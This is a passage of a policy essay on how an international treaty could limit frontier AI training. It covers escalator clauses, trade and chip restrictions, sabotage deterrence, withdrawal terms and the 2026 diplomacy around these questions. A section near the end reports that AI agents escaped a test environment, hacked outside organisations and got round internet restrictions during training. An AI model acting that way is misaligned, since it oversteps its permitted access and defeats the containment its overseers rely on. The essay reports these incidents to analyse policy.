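In February 1938 the three parties asked Japan whether it was building battleships above the treaty's ceiling of 35,000 tons. Japan refused to say, so the parties invoked the second escalator and agreed in June on a new ceiling of 45,000 tons. They did not know that the previous November Japan had begun building the Yamato, a ship of more than 60,000 tons with 18-inch guns.

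The escalator clause did not bring Japan in, and the parties badly underestimated what Japan was building. It did let them raise the limit together instead of abandoning it, though the war ended the arrangement little more than a year later. The parties also differed in how quickly they could use the looser limits. The United States had designed its next battleships to take either 14-inch or 16-inch guns, and it switched to 16-inch. Britain had already ordered 14-inch guns for its next battleships and kept them.

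An AI version might let every party train up to the size of the largest run outside the treaty. If the limit were 10²⁵ FLOP and an outsider completed a run of 4 × 10²⁵, the parties could train up to 4 × 10²⁵. A party with 100,000 H100-equivalents could match the outsider's run in about 12 days at the speed assumed earlier, if it had kept its chips and staff ready.

The trigger is harder to design. A battleship sits in a dockyard for years, but satellite images don't show the size of a training run. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, discusses a similar problem among companies. He defends pauses in which a developer stops first and resumes if the others do not follow, but he concedes that deciding when to resume means acting on ambiguous evidence, which companies seldom do. Governments would usually have similarly ambiguous evidence about an outsider. The naval parties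 dealt with this problem in 1938 by asking the outsider a direct question and treating its refusal to answer as grounds to act. An AI treaty could provide for that in advance.

Unlike with battleships, escalation would also give the parties less warning of a breakout, because a higher limit shortens the time a breakout takes, as *AI breakout time* argues. A clause that any oversized foreign run could trigger would let a weak outsider determine when the limit rises for everyone, or give a party that wanted to race an excuse to do so. The American bill that would have lifted the ban on nuclear testing because of North Korea's tests had this defect. The 1930 wording is safer because it required the outsider's building to affect the party's security.

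### What the Montreal Protocol did to trade

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, mainly chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). Its parties had to stop importing these chemicals from non-parties within a year after it took effect, and later to stop exporting to them. They also agreed to list products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators, and stop importing those from non-parties. They considered a wider ban on goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with CFC solvents, but judged it impractical. A non-party could avoid the restrictions by showing that it met the protocol's limits.

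The Montreal Protocol took effect on 1 January 1989 with 29 states and the European Community, which together used about 82% of the world's supply of the controlled chemicals. Every UN member has since joined. Barrett credits the protocol's trade restrictions with deterring free riders. The usual example is South Korea, an exporter of cars and electrical goods, which joined in 1992.

The evidence that trade restrictions drew in outsiders is weaker for the two largest holdouts, China and India, which had objected to the cost of substitutes for CFCs. In 1990 the parties set up a fund to help poorer countries pay for substitutes, and promised to enlarge it if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Poorer members also had ten extra years to comply, and substitutes were getting cheaper. All of this happened within a few years, so nobody can say how many states the trade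 restrictions alone would have brought in. The restrictions probably mattered most to states that sold goods to members, and the money to other states.

Countries that gave up CFCs could buy other chemicals that kept food just as cold, but there is no such replacement for frontier training, although members could offer states that give it up the use of their existing models. An AI treaty that restricted trade would therefore have to impose heavier losses on outsiders than the Montreal Protocol did, or offer more to states that joined. It would also need something like the Protocol's exemption for outsiders that comply, because Taiwan makes most of the world's AI processors and cannot join most treaties as a state.

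### Chips for members only

In AI, advanced chips are the obvious good to withhold from outsiders. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, under which a state could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its rules for frontier AI. The proposal is modeled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty and builds on existing export controls.

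Scher, Abecassis and two colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's Technical Governance Team go further in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Their agreement would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored site. At the speed assumed earlier, 16 such chips reach 10²² FLOP in 18 days and 10²⁴ in about five years. Someone with a small cluster could therefore evade the monitoring rule quite easily but would struggle to break the ban.

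A council, at first just the United States and China, would govern the agreement. Members would not export AI chips, or the equipment and materials for making them, to non-member states, and could not assist those states' AI projects in other ways. States that joined could expect security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, while those that stayed out and kept developing AI could expect sanctions and visa bans. If those measures failed, members could disrupt an outsider's AI project and even disable its hardware.

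Scher and colleagues expect the influence of the United States and China to bring in nearly every other state, but they think the rest can't be ignored. They estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without global enforcement, the next developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. The second estimate is close to the lower end of the 1.7 to 4.2 years calculated earlier for a state with a hundredth of the frontier's computation to catch up.

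An outsider that was denied chips could still get good models. DeepSeek trained R1 with about four times the computation that the agreement would permit, and OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120B with about five times the permitted amount. Anyone can download both. An outsider would therefore start with models that members could no longer train, although members could keep using them too.

Some steps of the scheme also impose more than others on a state that never consented to it. A government needs no one's permission to refuse to sell chips, subject to its trade agreements. But the UN Charter forbids disabling a foreign data centre by force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authority, and few lawyers would call a training run an armed attack. The United States and China can each veto Council action, so the Council could authorise force against a small state but not against either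 of them. Supporters can answer that a dangerous project would put people everywhere at risk without their consent. That answer is only as strong as the evidence that the particular project is dangerous, which the scheme's members would be judging themselves.

Poorer states have reason to resent the agreement even if nobody threatens them. Two rich or powerful countries would decide which models the world may train, after training their own. India refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty because it divided states in a similar way. The Montreal Protocol eased this division by giving poorer states money and extra time, and access to AI infrastructure might do the same here. But members could cut off access to their data centres within hours, whereas a poorer state keeps a chemical plant that the Montreal fund helped pay for. Poorer states would have better reason to join if the treaty guaranteed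 their access or let them host some of the hardware under inspection.

The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* rejects nuclear non-proliferation as a model for limiting AI. Five recognised states had nuclear weapons when the Non-Proliferation Treaty was ratified, and four more have since acquired them. The article argues that American power did far more than the treaty to keep the number down: most allies held back because they believed the United States would defend them, Israel built its arsenal when that support was uncertain, and South Korea and Japan are reconsidering for the same reason. It argues that Washington can't offer a comparable guarantee for AI because cyberattacks are already so common that no leader would give up the best tools on the promise that someone else will punish the attacker.

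The argument about alliances is persuasive, but the count of nuclear states supports a narrower conclusion. The treaty failed worst with outsiders, since three of the four newcomers (India, Pakistan and Israel) never joined and so were not bound by it, while only North Korea joined and then left. The treaty also helped the United States use its power, because inspectors could warn of a violation and allies could tell whether their neighbours were keeping the same promise. This suggests that an AI agreement should include whatever makes a state feel safe without its own frontier models. Shared cyber defences are one candidate, though the Washington Free Beacon's objection would apply if they were much worse than the tools a state could build for itself.

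### Chips that run models but cannot train them

In October 2026, a group of 26 researchers, several of them at the University of California, Berkeley, published a proposal for a "hardwired pause", a different way to limit what outsiders can do. Chipmakers would stop producing chips that can train frontier models and instead produce chips that can only run models the authorities have approved. Krueger (2026), one of the 26, stresses in *The midterms weren’t really about data centers* that such chips could not advance the frontier even if someone stole, seized or smuggled them.

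A hardwired pause would ease the conflict between denying chips and attracting members, because the parties could sell inference-only chips (chips that run models but are impractical for training) to almost anyone. Under an ordinary export ban, every chip sold to an outsider is a risk, so the parties have to withhold the economic benefits of AI along with the means to train it.

*Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, an essay by Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday that Mint also published in English, describes one kind of chip that can't train models because the manufacturer builds an approved model's design and weights into the circuits. Such chips exist, but few buyers want them while a better model comes out every few months. A pause would remove that drawback. As production of these chips grew, members would retire the older chips that can train. Scientists could still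 use some of the older chips at internationally governed sites, where everybody could see what the chips were running.

The plan relies on the same narrow supply chain as the other proposals. Each of ASML's most advanced machines ships in enough containers to fill 20 trucks and three cargo planes, and ASML depends on mirrors from one German firm, Zeiss. Koopmanschap and Barten think factories for frontier chips are too large and complex to keep secret today, and they would halt production at any factory that inspectors could not track. *The Closing Window* (2026) agrees that new chips are much easier to track than those already sold, but warns that this would change if production spread to more companies or no longer required enormous factories.

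Chips already in use are the weak point. Krueger says the group's analysis suggests governments could locate more than 99.9% of them, compared with 98.5% in Plan A. But 0.1% of the 20.2 million chips discussed earlier is about 20,000. In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, Fithian estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months. A project that controlled all 20,000 missing chips would need about two years to repeat that run if the chips were as fast as OpenAI's.

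Better methods would shorten this. If methods improved by a factor of 1.6 a year, the lowest estimate in the earlier table, then after ten years a project could repeat the Astra run in five months with about 900 chips. If they improved threefold a year, it would need only two chips. The second figure is unrealistic, because the trend was measured while developers had millions of chips and would be unlikely to continue for a decade without them. Surpassing Astra would also take more than repeating it. Still, the figure shows why Eichengreen and colleagues make the length of the pause depend on how fast training becomes more efficient. Anyone who promises ten years is assuming that this progress will be slow or that governments will also restrict research.

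The group studied only a pause that both the United States and China want, provided each can verify that the other has paused. It does not claim that the plan would work on a superpower that refused. Fithian told Nautilus that other countries could slow such a country down a lot, but that imposing a pause on it would be much harder than agreeing on one. China makes its own AI chips and the second-best kind of lithography machine, though it still needs some imported components. It also refines most of the world's rare earths, which are among the materials the plan would control, so it could put pressure on the coalition in return.

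Smaller states would also face a political drawback. Whoever approves the models would decide which models everyone else's chips could run, and the developers of the approved models would face no new competitors for years. Eichengreen and colleagues acknowledge that these companies could become privileged monopolists unless governments regulate them. A government that distrusts American and Chinese models might prefer an old chip that can run any model.

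### Will China accept second place?

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will refuse any agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be prepared to threaten throttling (measures that hold back China's AI development) to get a deal that restrains both countries.

A treaty that sets lower limits for some states than for others may hold for a while and then lose a state it was meant to restrain. In the 1922 naval treaty, Japan accepted a battleship fleet about three fifths the size of the American one. Fourteen years later it left the naval treaty system because the other powers would not grant it equality.

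China could still catch up with the United States under an equal compute limit, because developers in both countries could do training runs of the same size and the advantage of older, larger American models would shrink as methods improved. China would have more to fear from a treaty that let American companies keep using models above the limit for research, or from one that froze each country's stock of chips. Negotiators could remove much of China's grievance by restricting the use of those older models or by letting China train models up to the same level.

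A threat of throttling makes refusal less attractive to China, but how much less depends on whether the United States is still training. If the United States has stopped, China would catch up in about 1.6 years, by the slower of the two earlier estimates. Throttling that stopped all growth in China's computing power would extend this to 2.1 years, a gain of six months for the United States. If the United States were still training, China could catch up without new chips only if its methods improved faster than American ones. The threat is therefore strongest before a pause, when the alternative to a deal is a race that China expects to lose, and throttling China as a punishment after the United States has stopped would come too late.

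Throttling could also cover models and methods. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind American ones, and estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow the American lead in ways such as copying outputs and reusing proven techniques. Cutting off that help completely would therefore add about seven months to the American lead. The article concludes that the United States could slow its own developers without losing its lead, and may not need an agreement with China to regulate them. If so, it has time to negotiate. But this applies to a modest slowdown, and a long halt would use up even a 14-month lead.

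The most serious objection is that the United States has restricted chip sales to China since 2022, and China has responded by stockpiling foreign chips and building its own industry. Each further threat gives China another reason to do so. An offer to end the restrictions would give China something to gain from a deal, but only if China believed that the next American president would honor it. The United States would also have to accept the risk of facing a stronger rival if the agreement collapsed.

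### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (a safety researcher, a former head of Google and the founder of an AI data company) rely on a harsher threat. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they argue that rivals will sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance before it succeeds, and that expecting sabotage can deter a state from trying. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Rivals would start with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run. They could then openly attack a data centre's power or cooling and, as a last resort, destroy the building. To reduce the risk of escalation, the paper recommends clear warnings about which projects would provoke which response, and data centres far from cities.

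The threat of sabotage applies to states whether or not they have signed the treaty. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a state gets 5 by developing alone and 3 if everybody waits. If rivals would ruin its project with probability r, leaving it with nothing, then developing is worth 5(1 − r), which falls below 3 once r passes 40%. If developing alone would bring a permanent victory worth 20, r has to pass 85%. Sabotage is therefore least likely to deter a state that expects a permanent victory, which is the case the strategy was designed for, unless the state also expects a punishment beyond losing the project.

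Rivals would also have to find the project before attacking it. A large data centre is hard to hide, but a state could conceal a better training method that needs a tenth of the chips, and its engineers would still know the method after an attack. A government unsure how far its rival had progressed might attack too late, or attack a project that posed no danger.

Escalation between nuclear powers is an even greater worry. The victim of a covert attack might not know who was responsible or how far it would go, and a strike on a data centre that also served the armed forces could look like the opening of a war. A threat to attack is credible only if the attacker fears the rival's AI more than retaliation, and in that case the two sides could end up exchanging strikes that both had hoped to avoid. The threat is most usable against small states without nuclear weapons, because they can't retaliate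 in the same way, but those states can also be restrained by other means, such as refusing them chips.

The threat of sabotage could support a treaty as an unspoken last resort, because a government that knows its rivals might attack an unexplained data centre has a reason to let inspectors check what it is used for. But rivals that can already wreck each other's projects at an acceptable risk have little need for a treaty. If they can't, writing the threat into one mainly gives outsiders a reason to bury their data centres.

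### How easily should a party be able to leave?

Finke's withdrawal clause gives parties a peaceful way to respond to an outsider that is catching up. A party could leave by giving four months' notice and naming the extraordinary events that led it to withdraw. The fastest frontier data centre so far took four months to build, so a party that gives notice when an outsider that already has its chips starts construction would be free of the limit at about the time the outsider can switch them on.

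That leaves no room for delay. If intelligence agencies take two months to notice the site and ministers spend another month arguing, the outsider can train for three months before the party may respond. The party might still finish first, since it probably has more chips. But an outsider that installs its chips in an existing building may be ready in much less than four months. Finke accepts that the period would have to change if construction got faster, and says it is based on the assumption that parties can't reliably predict or prevent an outsider's growth. If chip sales were tracked well, parties could be warned when the outsider bought its chips, and the notice could be longer.

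Four months' notice is already short, at the 28th percentile of the 86 international agreements that Koremenos and Nau analysed. The argument against such a short period is that it encourages parties to defect. A party could obey the limit while it bought chips and designed its next model, then give notice and train lawfully four months later. If the others needed a year from that notice to restart their own programmes, it would have eight months alone. A party could leave even without an outsider to respond to, because it usually decides for itself which events count as extraordinary enough to justify withdrawal.

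North Korea is the standard example of the danger of letting states leave a treaty. It announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. According to Finke, the United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate, but this did not prevent the test. By contrast, the 1963 test ban survived even though it allowed parties to leave on only three months' notice, but it also allowed them to keep testing underground.

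Finke defends an exit clause by arguing that states are more likely to violate an agreement that takes away too much of their freedom, especially if their views about AI may change quickly. A lawful withdrawal also gives the other parties notice, which a secret violation does not. That is a good reason to include a clause, but it doesn't settle how long the notice period should be. A shorter period makes it easier for a party to respond to an outsider, but gives the remaining parties less protection from a member that simply wants to leave.

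A treaty could include an escalator clause that lets parties match an outsider's training runs within weeks, under shared rules and up to a stated size, while requiring a year's notice for full withdrawal. A party that honestly feared an outsider would then have little need to leave. A party that gave notice anyway would show that it had another motive, and the others would have a year to prepare.

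### Who has to ratify before the limit binds?

These terms take effect only once the treaty enters into force. Negotiators could make entry into force depend on ratification by a list of named states, by a set number of states, or by the United States and China alone.

| Rule | Earlier example | What could go wrong with an AI limit |
|---|---|---|
| Every key state must ratify | Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, 44 named states | Any one of them can block the limit or charge for its consent |
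| A fixed number must ratify | Montreal Protocol, 11 states with two thirds of consumption | The limit may bind states that have few chips and miss one that has many |
| The United States and China must ratify | SALT I, United States and Soviet Union | Others keep developing and may still receive chips |

If a treaty takes effect only once every key state has joined, none of them is bound while a rival stays free. But any one of them can then block the treaty, and the test ban, which needs 44 particular states to ratify it, is still not in force after three decades. The list for AI would be shorter, but it would probably include states that make chips or could buy many of them, and each could hold out for concessions. Members could also drop the requirement later and go ahead without the holdout. As in Barrett's five-country example, that possibility gives a holdout reason to doubt the threat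 that there will be no treaty without it.

Requiring only a set number of ratifications is clearly unsuitable, because twenty states without data centres could meet the requirement. The Montreal Protocol also required the ratifying states to account for a share of world consumption, which ensured that its trade restrictions covered a large market from the first day. The nearest equivalent in AI would be a share of the world's computing power. But on Epoch AI's figures, the United States alone would meet a two-thirds requirement. The threshold would have to exceed 90% to make China's ratification necessary. Because the United States and China together have only 82%, the treaty would then also need ratification by countries with nearly half of the remaining computing power. It is simpler for the treaty to name the United States and China as states that must ratify before it takes effect.

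A two-country rule is also the fastest. The AI Futures Project's Plan A, as Semafor describes it, likewise starts with the United States and China cooperating on a temporary pause. But even two ratifications may be out of reach. In *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie Harris, a co-founder of the AI security firm Gladstone AI, tells Shapira that a treaty is a "non-starter" because the Senate would have to ratify it. He expects the two presidents to deal with each other directly after an AI disaster that kills people.

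An American president can conclude some international agreements without the approval of two thirds of the Senate. Congress approved the SALT I interim agreement on missiles by joint resolution, which needs only ordinary majorities in both houses. An agreement made on the president's authority alone would be even quicker, but the next president could also drop it quickly, and China would know that when deciding how much to give up.

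The United States and China could limit their own training through a bilateral agreement, but they would need help to deny chips to everyone else. ASML is Dutch, TSMC is Taiwanese, and two of the three makers of high-bandwidth memory are South Korean. The training limit could therefore take effect once the United States and China accepted it, and the trade restrictions could follow once the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea made commitments. Taiwan would have to commit by some means other than ratification, and China would have to tolerate that.

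## In what order should restraint, verification and signature come?

Neither the United States nor China currently limits frontier training by its developers, admits the other's inspectors or has signed a treaty requiring either step. People who want a limit disagree about which of these to change first. If governments sign long before the limit takes effect, developers have time to rush through training runs. If one government restrains its developers before others have agreed, developers elsewhere can keep training. If everyone spends years building inspection tools first, frontier AI keeps advancing in the meantime.

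### Tools first

*Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed in July 2026, puts verification first. It calls for American support for joint work with other countries on the technology and institutions they would need to "deliberately pace the frontier" (quoted in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*), but leaves open whether anyone will slow down.

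A government can agree to this without deciding how dangerous AI is, so people who disagree about the risk can support it. The tools would also make a later halt much less disruptive. The AI Futures Project thinks that if the United States and China decided to stop tomorrow, each might have to switch off most of its AI chips, because a milder arrangement would be hard to make robust quickly. With preparation, technicians could alter existing chips so that they can run models but not train them, and companies could keep serving customers during the halt.

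Developing verification tools first takes time. If each year's largest training run is worth fifteen of the previous year's, as estimated earlier, then after two years spent on tools the largest run would be worth 225 of today's. Inspectors would also have more untraced chips to look for. Research on verification has no natural end, either. In 1959, new earthquake data made secret nuclear tests look harder to detect than scientists had thought. A government that dislikes limits can always argue that the tools need another year. The programme would be safer if governments fixed a date on which to decide, using whatever tools work by then.

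### Limits at home, then abroad

The AI Futures Project's Plan A put international coordination ahead of serious domestic rules. Soon afterwards, in August 2026, the group suggested that starting with domestic rules might be better. It thinks the American government could already make its companies slow down with almost no preparation, and it proposes to begin with crude rules and replace them with finer ones.

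The crudest rule is a temporary pause, during which companies would have to spend all their computation on serving outside customers. Next, the government could let training resume but require each company to use at least 70% of its computation for customers and 25% for safety research whose results it publishes, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Alternatively, the government could let companies use AI in their own research only if the model had finished training at least nine months earlier. A final rule would cap the risk each company may create, as judged by independent assessors with access to its systems.

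The government would first set the cap on risk at whatever level the United States could achieve alone. It could then tighten the cap if China adopted similar rules, or relax it if China sped up. For illustration, the AI Futures Project supposes that AI development at full speed carries a 75% chance that AI systems irreversibly take control, and that careful regulation could cut this to 40% without letting China get ahead. It suggests that three companies might then each be allowed to create a risk of about 1% a month, which adds up to 40% in about seventeen months. The group calls this threshold "enormously high", and the numbers, though hypothetical, show how little safety it expects from one country acting alone.

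The AI Futures Project puts the United States' lead over China at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted, because Chinese developers would have no newer American models and methods to copy. This estimate falls between the catch-up formula's results of nine months and 1.6 years. If American companies needed three months to return to full speed, they could halt completely for about nine months without falling behind. The group accepts that domestic rules can gain about a year at most, whereas an international agreement could gain years or even decades.

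Using that year early may leave none of it for later, when models are more dangerous. The AI Futures Project replies that American companies can't yet protect their models from foreign spies, so racing ahead might hand China better models. Slowing down while improving security could lengthen the lead. This is plausible, but it depends on companies using the time to fix their security. The project's members disagree about whether the government should slow development sharply now, but they agree that companies and the government should try out milder slowdowns immediately.

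### Companies and allies first

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposed a different route in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He would start with companies and allied states and seek a global agreement afterwards. In his three steps, outside evaluators would first work inside AI companies, the companies would then coordinate their pace, and global cooperation would follow. According to the Indian news agency ANI, Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised to match it. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* lists both men and Elon Musk among the technology leaders who called for slower development that month.

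Few companies can train frontier models, and they can admit evaluators within weeks. Evaluators who had learned to spot a forbidden run at Anthropic or OpenAI would also know what a foreign inspector needs to see. Because the main suppliers of chips and chipmaking machines are in allied countries, a coalition of allies could offer China these goods or withhold them.

Companies that stay out can win customers from those that slow down, just as a state outside an agreement gains on those inside it. An agreement among competitors to slow down may also break competition law unless a government approves it. The AI Futures Project thinks companies that trusted the same risk assessments could reduce their risks step by step, although any one of them could send the others back to racing. China would be joining under rules that others had already written, which India refused to do with both the Non-Proliferation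 Treaty and the test ban.

### A halt agreed by two governments

Scher and colleagues want the halt much earlier. Their draft agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. The United States and China would go first and introduce the agreement in stages. The case for this order is that a very strict limit doesn't require perfect verification tools. Inspectors can count chips and confirm that a data centre is switched off with existing methods, but a looser limit would require them to tell permitted training from forbidden training.

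Introducing an agreement in stages makes sense because a ban on large training runs does little until inspectors know where the chips are. Staging also lets two governments start without waiting for 190 others. If Scher and colleagues are right about how fast the next developer would catch up, the two would have perhaps a couple of years to bring other states in or cut off their supply of chips.

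Stopping before there is a plan for resuming is risky. The AI Futures Project warns that a long agreement could leave many chips that nobody is using to make AI more capable. If the agreement collapsed, developers could start using them all for that purpose at once, and progress might be faster than it would have been without a halt. To deter this, Plan A includes what the group calls "mutually assured compute destruction", in which, as the name suggests, both sides would lose their chips if the agreement broke down. Governments might find this provision harder to accept than the halt itself.

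### No slowdown while rivals continue

At least until recently, the Trump administration rejected all of these sequences. In Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. (SI stands for "super intelligence", the administration's preferred name for AI.) Trump had long argued that regulation would hold back American companies and help China lead (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that a technological lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

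A government that gives up its lead before negotiating has less to bargain with. And if American officials are right that a rival's AI is more dangerous than their own, slowing down alone would make their country less safe. But China can make the same argument. If both governments insist that the other go first, both will keep developing AI, even if each would prefer that both waited.

### China's official position

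Chinese officials have asked for broad international governance of AI. On 28 September 2026 a journalist asked the Foreign Ministry whether China's new AI dialogue with the United States meant it was moving towards the narrower American approach, which focused on safety and warnings between particular parties. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, answered that the United Nations should remain the main channel for building fair AI governance, and that China was also willing to keep talking with the United States. *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026), published by the Chinese service of the Russian news agency Sputnik, reports his answer.

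Xi Jinping put the aim in similar terms when he met Trump in November. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported him as saying that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. Neither statement mentions a limit on training or whether verification should come before one.

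Working through the United Nations would give poorer states a voice in rules that will affect them, and might make them less likely to stay out. It would also be slow, which would suit a country that wants time to catch up. These statements don't show which motive matters more. Chinese accounts of Xi's September meeting with Trump also stressed "respect, fairness and reciprocity", according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. Analysts told CNA that China was ready to answer new American restrictions in kind. If so, it might also reciprocate an offer of restraint.

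### "We stop if you stop by this date"

In a conditional commitment, a state promises to stop only if its rival does too. The American government might announce in June that its developers will not start any training runs above the limit from 1 January if China makes the same promise and admits inspectors by 1 December. If China refuses, the promise lapses and American developers have lost no time.

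A unilateral halt, such as Gorbachev's in 1985, begins before anyone knows what the rival will do. Kennedy's 1963 halt also began at once, but it was to last only while other states refrained too.

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, if the United States has already stopped unconditionally, China gets 5 by developing and 3 by stopping, so it develops. If the United States will stop only when China does, China gets 3 by stopping and 1 by refusing, so it stops.

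That holds only if China believes the promise, because once China has stopped, the United States could get a payoff of 5 by breaking its word. As in the assurance game, China must think the chance that the United States will keep its promise is more than one third, or about 85% if being left behind would be a disaster.

The United States has to worry that China will only pretend to stop. Suppose the United States would notice with probability v and go back to developing. Pretending is then worth 5(1 − v) + v, or 5 − 4v, to China, while honest restraint is worth 3, so China does better by restraining itself only when v is above 50%. Verification therefore has to be ready by the date in the promise, but not when the promise is made. A conditional commitment lets governments announce the limit first and build the inspections under a deadline, without any of them waiting alone.

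A president's announcement might not be enough to persuade China. Congress could pass a law under which the limit takes effect automatically once a named body confirms that China has met stated conditions. A president who changed his mind would then have to ask Congress to repeal it. The conditions would have to be observable by both sides, such as the number of data centres inspectors have visited. A condition such as "comparable restraint" would let either government claim the other had failed.

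The two countries could also halt training in steps. If they restrained a tenth of their training at a time, each would need the same confidence before every step, but a state whose rival cheated would lose only about a tenth as much before finding out. Developers could rush to train new models before the later steps took effect, so the promise would also need a cut-off date for new models, no later than the day of the announcement.

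American politics made such promises harder to judge in late 2026. The Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November, and Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, told CNA that Trump now had less room to deliver what he had promised. Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit said that Beijing still saw Trump as a check on people in Washington who wanted a harder line. But some Democrats in Congress want more restraint on AI than Trump does. VOA quotes one of them, Representative Yassamin Ansari, calling on Congress to pause advanced AI development.

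If the rival refuses a conditional offer, the state that made it loses nothing but also achieves nothing. Under the AI Futures Project's domestic plan, a state starts limiting training without the rival's consent and adjusts to what the rival does. It gives up some of its lead in return for a period of safer development and some practice in enforcing limits. A state with a long lead can spare some of it, while a state that is level with its rival has more reason to insist on stopping together.

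### When companies stopped and their rivals did not

Several AI companies paused parts of their work in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and software, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked other organisations during tests.

OpenAI said on 18 August that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on models it was preparing to release. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), it also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

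Competitors kept releasing models. The technology site 9to5Mac reported that Musk's AI company released Grok 4.6 on 12 August, and Bloomberg reported that the Chinese developer DeepSeek released an experimental model on 21 August. Anthropic and OpenAI then released new models on 1 and 3 September.

OpenAI stopped again in late September, after an agent in a training run got round its internet restrictions. This wider pause covered all other training, testing and use of the company's most capable models that let them operate software tools, according to the Press Trust of India. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards, so the pause had no fixed end. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved a model planned for October. Google announced its new flagship model, Gemini 4 Argon, on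 30 September, though it was available at first only to a restricted group.

No competitor is known to have stopped training because OpenAI did. Meta had delayed a model over its own safety and security concerns, but its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied in mid-September that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, according to the Indian news site ETV Bharat.

The pauses show that a leading company can stop some of its most valuable work while others carry on, but they are little evidence of what states would do. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped because their own systems had misbehaved, and neither offered to stay stopped if others joined, so their rivals had no offer to accept or reject. A model that a rival released in August had probably finished most of its training before the pause began, so its release doesn't show that the rival sped up to take advantage. The first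 pause lasted two weeks, while the initial term that Finke recommends for an international limit is five years, or 130 times as long. Governments will also be slower than companies to accept the risk of falling behind, because they may fear for their country's security as well as the loss of customers.

### What governments agreed in 2026

None of the four main results of AI diplomacy in late 2026 limits training.

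| Result | Who took part | Who was absent | What it provides |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", 21 September | Leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission | United States, China, and at first Britain and France | Calls for testing, common standards and perhaps a new institution |
| American-Chinese dialogue and incident channel, September | United States, China | All other states | Talks, and a way to warn each other of serious incidents |
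| Paris Call, 9 November | Nine states and nine companies | United States, China, Google, Meta, xAI | Promises on evaluation, reporting and ways to shut models down |
| Shenzhen understanding, 19 November | United States, China | All other states | Human involvement in military decisions that use AI |

Finland and Norway launched the first of these at the United Nations. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) gives the full text, which asks companies to let independent evaluators test models before release. It also asks UN members to consider an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together "when capability thresholds are crossed". These thresholds are the closest the call comes to a limit, but crossing one would only lead to a meeting. *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (Hindustan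 Times, 2026) points out that the call does not define the thresholds or bind anyone. China did not sign at the launch, although it says it prefers to work through the United Nations, as the proposal would.

Britain and France signed the Paris Call in November, along with Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone (Government of the Netherlands, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft also signed, but no Chinese developer did. The companies promised to build mechanisms that can shut down their models "including during training and internal use". These mechanisms would help a company obey a limit, but the declaration doesn't say when companies must use them. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that the French group CeSIA said the declaration lacked teeth.

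The Paris Call does bring some verification forward. Governments promised safe channels for whistleblowers, and the signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations. The Dutch government's version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) also list verification among the areas that urgently need results. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) omits the word from the same sentence, so the governments may still have been changing the text on the day they signed it.

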